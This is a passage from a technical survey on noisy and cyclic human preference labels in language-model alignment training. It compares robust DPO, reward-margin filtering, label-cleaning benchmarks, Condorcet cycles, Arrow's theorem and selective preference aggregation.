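- Robust DPO: [(1 − ε) L(z) − ε L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, limits the model's confidence. With ε = 10%, the loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed the second loss so that random flips cancel out on average. A correct label contributes its loss with probability 1 − ε and a flipped one with probability ε. The L(−z) terms cancel, leaving

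[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(z) / (1 − 2ε) = L(z).

Neither loss identifies which labels are wrong. Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, the conservative DPO loss simplifies to L(z) + εz and the robust DPO loss to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). Conservative DPO therefore penalizes every preferred response's lead at the same constant rate, while robust DPO rewards every lead at a constant rate. Around a cycle of preferences the z terms sum to zero, so both losses are lowest when the responses have equal scores, as in plain DPO.

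These z terms are closely related to the win-loss rate. Their total over all the labels on a prompt is the sum of each response's score multiplied by its net wins (wins minus losses). Robust DPO therefore gives an extra push to responses that win more comparisons than they lose.

The theory behind robust DPO assumes that the flip rate ε is known. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. Their bound implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data, or about 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

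One test of robust DPO used film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Each prompt had four reviews, enough for ranking, but even with labels for all six pairs, repair by win-loss rate would reduce the error rate only from 40% to about 37%. Robust DPO did much better because it learned one rule, what a positive review looks like, from about 10,000 pairs. Most preferences are harder to learn than sentiment, so this test probably overstates how well robust DPO would work on them.

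Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, it improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

### Finding wrong labels with reward models

Another approach is to train reward models on the labels and look for pairs on which they disagree with the label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair they computed the average margin

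μ = (1/10) Σ [r_m(preferred) − r_m(rejected)],

where r_m is the score from model m. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those same labels.

Low margins were a good sign of wrong labels. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. Reversing the labels of those lowest 500 pairs would therefore make 83.6% of them match GPT-4's choices. By comparison, about half of the labels that ELSPR dropped for conflicting with its ordering matched people's choices. The first figure is based on agreement with GPT-4 and the second on agreement with people, and the first covers only the pairs with the lowest margins.

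Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on separate tenths of the data, sorted by margin. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance, and models trained on the next two performed near chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two improved the models trained on them.

This method can spot a wrong label that isn't part of any cycle, because the reward models have learned from other prompts. It also shares a weakness with ranking. If most annotators prefer longer responses, the reward models learn to score longer responses higher, and the method may flag the few labels that correctly favor a shorter one.

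### Buying more labels for the same pair

A team with enough money can have more people label each pair. Wang and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labelers, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16% if errors are independent. A majority vote of three would reduce that to about 7%.

It is often better to spend money on labeling new pairs than on relabeling old ones. Under the flip model, a label's value grows with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds chance, so three labels on three different pairs are worth nearly twice as much as a majority vote of three labels on one pair. Repeat labels make more sense for a test set, where each answer needs to be reliable, or when there are no new pairs to label.

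The same three labels could instead cover all the pairs among three responses. At a 10% error rate, the majority of three votes on one pair is wrong 2.8% of the time. Labeling each of the three pairs once and repairing the labels by win-loss rate gives more training pairs, 2.7 on average, but 7.4% of them are wrong.

| Method | What it needs | Works with one pair per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking within a prompt | At least three responses linked by comparisons | No |
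| Conservative or robust DPO | An estimate of the flip rate | Yes |
| Removing or flipping by reward margin | Reward models trained on the dataset | Yes |
| Removing or flipping by vote | Several existing reward models | Yes |
| Repeat labels | More annotators | Yes |

### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none of which ranks the responses to a prompt. At least three of the four datasets have only one pair per prompt or context, so they lack the multiple comparisons that ranking needs.

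For the main test, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' responses with a separate reward model. Each cell in the following table shows the average reward after removing the flagged pairs, followed by the average after flipping their labels.

| How the method flags pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
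| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Lowest margins from eight trained reward models | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six public reward models reject the label | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six reject the label | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
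| Lowest difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

The difficulty gap compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each of the two responses. The other three methods only remove data, two based on prompt topic and one based on the difficulty of the preferred response.

Removing pairs gave a higher reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping did better on two of the four datasets when labels were flagged only if all six reward models rejected them, perhaps because those flags are more reliable.

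This result is compatible with the gain from flipping that Wang and colleagues found, because they flipped only the labels with the lowest margins and measured a reward model's accuracy, whereas Yeh and Li trained a policy. The result is still evidence against reversing labels as part of repair, although a ranking reverses them based on other human labels rather than a reward model.

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that improved all four datasets. It also raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 11 of 16 tests with four other base models. But this method keeps the pairs whose labels match the reward models' scores, and another reward model then scores the result. If that model favors the same kinds of responses, its scores would overstate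 the benefit.

As a separate check, GPT-4o compared 200 responses from each model trained on cleaned data with those from the model trained on uncleaned data. The models whose data was cleaned by majority vote won or tied 65–77% of the time. These rates overstate the benefit because they count ties as successes. If 20% of comparisons were ties, a method with no effect would win or tie 60% of the time.

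Some of the differences are hard to attribute to label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the most suspicious labels, those that all six reward models reject, cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing every label that most of the models reject, which includes those same labels, raised it to 8.48. Training may have been unstable, in which case small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

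Yeh and Li also trained models with robust DPO. Without cleaning, it scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets (4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH, for example). This conflicts with the results of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues on similar data, and the flip rate or other settings may explain the difference. Removing pairs by majority vote raised robust DPO's reward on every dataset, so cleaning is still useful with a noise-tolerant loss.

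Ranking takes much less computation than the methods in the benchmark, because computing win-loss rates needs no language model. For about 160,000 pairs, Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o's scores cost $350, the vote takes less than 6 hours on four H200 processors, and the reward margins take less than 16 hours.

### How much harm wrong labels do

Cleaning can recover at most the performance lost to wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this loss in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained a smaller model, T5-Large, with DPO on labels with different error rates. Below a 30% error rate, ten more percentage points of error reduced the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained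 model still won more than half the time.

Two 2026 papers show a similar pattern. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, DPO's average win rate against the starting model across four settings fell from 76.7% to 69.7% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, and to 59.7% when they flipped 40%. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed to limit the influence of unreliable pairs, fell from 84.5% to 82.6% and 75.8% at the same noise levels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%.

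All of these flips are random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on response length. The following table shows how often models trained on Anthropic-HH gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
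| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, so even a perfect repair could have recovered only about that much. Flipping the same share according to length lowered it by 11.6 points. Dr.DPO was robust to the length-dependent flips at 10%, but at 20% and above it did worse than DPO and fell below chance. Ranking would probably not have helped either, since a consistent preference for length creates no cycles.

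Gao and colleagues tested random flips and two types of error that were more likely on close pairs, meaning those whose true scores were close. They found that the type of error made little difference, but none of the three favored a particular kind of response. The type did matter when they tried to clean the data by removing close pairs. This helped with both types of close-pair error, even when it discarded more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, because these are equally common among close and distant pairs.

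Ranking, by contrast, works best when labels are flipped at random on distant pairs, so combining the two methods might work better than either alone. However, Gao and colleagues' filter used the true scores, which a filter would have to estimate in practice.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to test rank aggregation against these alternatives on human labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes most existing methods for noisy preference labels as weighting, smoothing, filtering or dynamic margins, which require a larger score difference for some pairs than for others. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares its method with DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO, Dr.DPO and IPO, another variant of DPO, but not with ranking. The REPAIR experiments compare repaired labels only with the flipped ones.

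The choice of data partly explains the gap. Anthropic-HH, which is often used to test noise-tolerant methods, has one pair per context. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt but divided them into four separate pairs, so the data lacked the comparisons across pairs that ranking requires.

Summarize from Feedback would suit a direct test because many of its comparisons share a summary. Researchers could train the same reward model, judge and DPO policy on each of these versions of the data:

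- the original labels, with each pair shown to the judge in both orders
- the original labels with a noise-tolerant loss, where the model allows one
- the labels left after removing pairs that reward models reject, using reward models that did not train on those pairs
- labels repaired by win-loss rate
- the original labels without those that conflict with the ranking
- a third as many pairs with three labels each, to keep the number of labels equal

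Every version would need the same number of training updates and several training runs. The test labels should come from a majority vote of several annotators.

Researchers could first compare the cleaning methods without training the final models, which would take less compute. They could add known errors to the labels, some at random, some on close pairs and some based on response length, then count how many errors each method removes and how many correct labels it loses. Ranking should do best on the random errors. If reward margins find those errors just as well, ranking within a prompt would have little advantage for training a reward model or a DPO policy beyond its low compute requirements.

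## When contradictions reflect real differences in preference

A cycle can appear even when every label is right, either because annotators want different things or because one annotator judges different pairs by different criteria. Repair methods assume that at least one label in a cycle is wrong, so in these cases they hide a real difference, and the model may be trained on an ordering that few people hold.

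### Consistent annotators, cyclic majorities

The French mathematician Condorcet described the best-known case in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

- The first ranks them A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no annotator contradicts themselves. With three annotators, this happens if two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

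If each annotator labels all three pairs, every response has three wins and three losses, so every win-loss rate is zero, and repair drops all nine labels. Under Kemeny ranking, the annotators' own three rankings tie. Each contradicts four of the nine labels and goes against a two-thirds majority on one pair. The other three possible orders go against such a majority on two pairs.

Whether the cycle appears in a dataset depends on how the pairs are divided among labelers. Suppose a third of a large population holds each ranking. If one person labels all three pairs, the labels never form a cycle. If a different person labels each pair, the labels form a cycle a third of the time, whereas random labels would form one a quarter of the time.

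### Cycles in one person's judgments

A single annotator can also produce a cycle without making a mistake. Suppose summaries A, B, and C have accuracy scores of 6, 7, and 8 and lengths of 60, 80, and 100 words. The annotator picks the more accurate summary if the scores differ by at least two points, and otherwise picks the shorter one. The annotator therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Labeling the pairs again would produce the same cycle.

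The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a similar rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people gambles in which a larger prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Some participants chose the larger prize when the chances were close but the higher chance when the gap was wide, so their preferences formed cycles.

It is difficult to prove that a person has cyclic preferences, because someone whose preferences change over time can produce the same pattern while holding a consistent ordering at every moment. Any ordering of A, B and C satisfies either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person's choices come from a fixed mixture of orderings, the probabilities of those three choices must add to between 1 and 2. Condorcet's example is at the upper limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2. A person who makes each choice 80% of the time has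 a total of 2.4, which no such mixture can produce. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied tests of this kind in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and argued that convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals is rare.

Repeated labels help distinguish random errors from real differences in preference. The following table gives the chance that three responses form a cycle with one label per pair and with the majority of nine labels per pair. In the second row, a new randomly chosen annotator gives each label.

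| Source of the labels | One label per pair | Majority of nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| One true order, 20% random errors | 16% | 2% |
| Condorcet's three rankings in equal shares | 33% | 63% |
| The accuracy-and-length rule | 100% | 100% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% |

Collecting more labels for each pair can help show whether a cycle comes from noise or from real differences in preference. A cycle caused by noisy labels of one true order disappears from the majority preferences as labels are added, but it becomes more likely to appear if annotators are split evenly among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, as in Condorcet's example, because two-thirds of them prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so they don't allow this test.

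### How reward models combine different preferences

Real differences in preference affect a reward model even when they don't create cycles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or the day of the week. The reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine the preferences of everyone who labeled the data.

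Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on labels from people with different preferences combines those preferences by Borda count, which is here each response's average share of wins against the others. One response's learned score is higher than another's exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model flexible enough to give any response any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

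When annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by number of wins. The win-loss rate gives the same ranking, so repairing such data by win-loss rate produces the order that an unrestricted reward model would have learned from the original labels.

#### What happens to minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to afford college.

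Suppose 80 students each gain one unit of value when the chatbot omits the grant, and 20 students each lose 50. Together they gain 80 units and lose 1,000. The comparisons record only that 80% preferred the omission, so a reward model scores it higher. Repairing the labels would also remove the 80–20 split, the only remaining evidence of disagreement.

Numerical ratings can preserve how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average value of each response across the population. This requires people to use the rating scale in comparable ways, which is hard to check.

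#### When the Borda count overrules a majority

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, but B beats C by five to zero, so B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six. The win-loss rate and an unrestricted reward model therefore put B first, while Copeland and Kemeny put A first. Neither result is clearly wrong, since most annotators prefer A to B, but two rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

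Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda result may give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and the example shows why. If the three who prefer A falsely label C over B, B's wins fall from seven to four and A comes first. Each annotator's labels are still free of cycles, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the false ones.

#### Keeping the disagreement in the score

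Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, which combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The method detected the hidden difference between the two sets of labels and gave more uncertain scores where the goals conflicted. Penalizing this uncertainty greatly reduced how often the model preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

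### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem explains why no aggregation method settles these disputes in a fully satisfactory way. It concerns procedures that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more items into one consistent ranking. No such procedure can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- The result for A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they place other items.
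- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The win-loss rate and Kemeny ranking always produce an order, possibly with ties, but they break the second condition. In the example with five annotators, the win-loss rate ranks B above A. If C were removed from the set, the win-loss rate would rank A above B by three votes to two, even though every annotator's preference between A and B would be the same.

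This matters for training data because the set of responses to a prompt is usually arbitrary. A different sample from the same model could reverse the repaired label on a pair that appears in both samples. Choosing a method therefore means choosing which condition to give up. *Differential Voting* (2026) brings this choice into training. It offers loss functions that correspond to different voting rules, including Copeland and Kemeny, and analyzes which conditions each one meets.

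### Evidence of several orderings behind one set of labels

The Condorcet example shows that real differences in preference can create cycles, but not how often they do. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) identifies response style as one source of disagreement between annotators. Standard reward models and language model judges fail to account for this disagreement. Asking the same people again could correct a careless label, but it would not resolve a dispute over style.

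Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for several orderings behind a single language model's choices. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items on four tasks. Two tasks have correct answers (which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life), and two do not (which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine online experiment). Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four prompts, with repeated samples.

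They first tested whether one ordering with random noise could explain the choices. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then under a standard noise model A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The violations were larger than the noise model allows, and they remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the prompt and presentation order fixed.

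Some of these violations occur without a cycle. The test assumes that every item's score is equally noisy, but a model's scores may be noisier for some items than for others. Suppose a model's true order is A, B, C, and its score for A is much noisier than the other two. It might pick B over C 92% of the time, A over B 57% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. This breaks the rule because 69% is less than 92%, but the majority choices still follow the order A, B, C, so there is no cycle.

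#### Fitting a mixture

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, the mixture first selects ordering k with probability π_k. With probability α_k the choice is a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's scores. The chance that ordering k prefers item i to item j is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where θ_ik is the score of item i in ordering k. The next table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings share it equally.

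| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The mixture uses clearly more than one ordering in 19 of the 28 cases. In the other nine, it uses one or nearly one, even though the earlier test rejected a single ordering with equal noise. Something other than a mixture, such as uneven noise, probably explains the violations in those nine cases. The highest numbers of orderings are also uncertain, because the method became less reliable with five orderings in tests on simulated data.

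Chawla and colleagues checked for overfitting by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks, and small or absent on the other two.

The human answers to the Moral Machine are the most direct evidence about people. The mixture divides them into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and other high-status people at the expense of those groups. The third, with 15%, has no clear interpretation. Training on one aggregated ranking would hide the second group's preferences almost entirely. However, these dilemmas are designed to divide people, so people may disagree much less about which of two summaries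 is better.

#### When the extra orderings are mistakes

Several orderings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. Four of the seven models needed at least two orderings even for the city task, which has correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar results and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

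A mixture model fitted to preference labels cannot distinguish whether two conflicting orderings reflect different preferences or a mistake shared by some annotators. When repairing the labels, both orderings are worth keeping if two groups of annotators disagree about tone, but only one is if half the annotators missed the same factual error. Telling these cases apart requires checking the responses or asking annotators for their reasons.

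### Modeling the cyclic part directly

A preference model can also represent cycles instead of removing them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each response an ordinary score r and a vector that describes its place in a possible cycle. In the simplest version, the vector is a direction on a circle with angle φ, and the preference for response i over response j is

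s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + c sin(φ_j − φ_i).

The probability that i wins is σ(s), and c sets the strength of the cyclic part. Condorcet's example fits this formula. If A, B and C have equal scores and angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and c = 0.8, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 67% of the time.

An earlier method, the General Preference Model (GPM), uses only the vectors. On a single circle, a response can beat only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The responses in a cycle spread around the whole circle, so no response can beat all of them. Adding r solves this because a good enough response can outscore everything in the cycle. Adding dimensions also helps GPM, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there are still cycles whose responses cannot all be beaten by a single response.

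#### Constructed cycles

The clearest results come from cycles that Huang and colleagues built themselves. They used UltraFeedback's separate ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities to choose three responses such that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. They then labeled each pair using only the quality chosen for that pair, so the labels formed a cycle. In a second dataset, they added a response that beat the other three on all the chosen qualities.

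On this second dataset, the combined model learned faster than GPM and became more accurate. An ordinary reward model could fit at most five of the six labels for each prompt. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that people produce them, since an annotator who weighed the same qualities in the same way for every pair would not produce any.

#### Results on ordinary preference data

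Huang and colleagues also trained the models on an existing preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2. With Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 55.9% for Bradley-Terry to 57.6% for the combined model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. They highlight the part of the benchmark with several equally correct answers. The scores on that part are consistent with a set of 102 prompts, so the combined model's lead over Bradley-Terry there is two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

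Predicting cycles cannot explain these gains, because the benchmark's labels contain none. They place correct or accepted responses above rejected ones, which a single score can represent perfectly. The vectors may simply give the model more capacity. Huang and colleagues found that the vectors' average was not zero, although the theory requires it to be, and note that the cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ordinary ranking. Removing the limit on vector length changed average accuracy by −1.0 to +0.6 points, so gains of one or two points could also depend on design details.

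They then trained policies through self-play, in which a policy learns to produce responses that beat its earlier ones. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In Condorcet's example, that policy would give A, B and C equally often. This avoids declaring a winner, but two thirds of users would still prefer a different response from the one they received.

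The best policy reached a 46.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for self-play with a Bradley-Terry model. But in round t, its training schedule multiplies the ordinary score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, and by the third its multiplier is only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the ordinary score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy trained with this schedule scored 1.75 points higher than one trained with constant weights. The higher Arena-Hard win rate is therefore weak evidence that the cycles themselves contain useful information.

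### The case for treating cycles as errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed TCR to filter a judge's labels during training, argue that when one judge applies one criterion, cycles usually come from random error. A single criterion, such as accuracy, ranks the responses, so a judge who contradicts that ranking has probably made a mistake. They acknowledge that when several criteria produce genuine cycles, TCR may remove valid labels.

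Their own experiments don't quite meet the condition. The judge prompt in the main experiment lists five criteria, with weights from 30% for factual accuracy to 10% for handling ambiguity. If the judge applied these weights consistently, each response would have one weighted total, so the preferences would still contain no cycles. But a language model may emphasize accuracy in one comparison and readability in the next, as the annotator in the earlier example did with accuracy and length.

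The results of Chawla and colleagues also suggest that random error does not explain every inconsistency in a model's choices. But they don't show what share of cycles is due to error, and choosing between jokes or isotopes differs from judging two answers to a user's question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest checks that could help tell whether error is the cause, such as consulting several judges or looking for the same cyclic pattern across many prompts. If short answers regularly beat detailed ones, detailed ones beat friendly ones, and friendly ones beat short ones, random error would be an unlikely explanation.

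There is a practical reason to repair a cycle even when it reflects real differences in preference. Reward models and DPO policies cannot represent cycles, so training on the original labels loses that information anyway. Repair can either drop the disputed pairs or impose an order on them. Dropping them wastes some correct labels if the cycle comes from random error, but imposing an order when the differences are real trains the model to prefer a response that most annotators may have rejected. Dropping the pairs is therefore safer when the cause is unknown.

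### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) presents a ranking method that places responses in tiers and compares only responses from different tiers. The user sets a dissent limit τ, below 50%, and the method finds the tiers that allow the most comparisons without overruling more than that share of annotators on any pair.

The procedure has three steps:

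1. Draw an arrow from i to j if more than a share τ of annotators prefer i to j or have no preference between them. The arrow means that j cannot rank above i.
2. Put responses in the same tier if a path of arrows leads from each to the other.
3. Order the tiers so that all the remaining arrows point from higher tiers to lower ones.

The running time is proportional to the number of individual preferences. ELSPR forms similar groups, but then orders the responses within them.

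In an example from Kadekodi and colleagues, five people rank four items. With τ = 0, which requires unanimity, the result places A and B above C and D. If the method may overrule one person in five, it finds a single winner, and if it may overrule two, it ranks all four items. The user can inspect each result and see how much disagreement the method ignored to add each comparison.

In Condorcet's example, the three responses share one tier at every permitted value of τ, so the method never ranks a response above one that a two-thirds majority prefers to it. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response is alone in the top tier at some value of τ below 50%.

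#### How the rankings change with new data

Adding a response can merge two tiers of the selective ranking, but it can never reverse an existing comparison. The selective ranking therefore satisfies a weaker version of Arrow's second condition. The win-loss rate violates that condition more seriously because it can reverse a comparison. In the earlier example with five annotators, A beats B by three to two. With τ = 40%, adding C changes the selective ranking from A, B to A, B, C, whereas the win-loss rate moves B above A.

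Tiers can hide a unanimous preference, as the same example shows at τ = 0. All five annotators prefer B to C, but they disagree about A and B and about A and C. A must therefore share a tier with both, which puts all three together and loses the preference for B over C. The result at τ = 0 does not always show every comparison on which all users agree, although Kadekodi and colleagues describe it that way. A partial order without tiers could keep B over C and leave A unranked against both.

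Missing labels also limit the method. Kadekodi and colleagues recommend treating a missing preference as indifference, which guarantees that collecting the missing labels later will not reverse any comparison. But if five annotators each label different pairs, every pair has one label and four missing ones. Even a clear preference then has 80% dissent, and all the responses end up in one tier. The method therefore needs several people to label the same pairs, as well as several responses per prompt. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (Morel-Balbi and a co-author, 2025) also ranks items only partially, but it does so when the data are too limited to support a full order.

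#### Results so far

Kadekodi and colleagues compare selective rankings with those from Borda, Copeland and other methods on five datasets of votes, ratings and rankings, and conclude that selective rankings are more transparent and robust. In a case study on detecting toxic text, they report that selective aggregation can improve a model's performance and bring its predictions closer to those of a plurality of users. The study concerns toxicity labels, so it doesn't show how selective aggregation would affect a reward model or a policy trained on comparisons of responses.

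Hu and colleagues included selective aggregation as a baseline when they tested PGED on choosing responses. It averaged 53.9%, about the same as majority voting and three points below PGED. But the task required a single choice, so leaving the top responses tied had no benefit. Most of the questions also had checkable answers, whereas selective aggregation is meant for cases where people legitimately disagree.

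Preference training is a better fit because it can omit disputed pairs. In the admissions chatbot example, 20% of students disagree with the majority about whether the answer with grant information is better than the one without it. Setting τ at 10% would therefore leave the two answers unranked, and training would not push the chatbot toward either one. With τ at 20% or more, training would follow the majority's preference.

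This protection depends on having enough annotators per pair to include someone from the minority. If 20% of the population disagrees and five randomly chosen people label the pair, there is a 33% chance that all five come from the majority. With three people, the chance is 51%. When this happens, the pair looks unanimous, and even the strictest setting ranks it.
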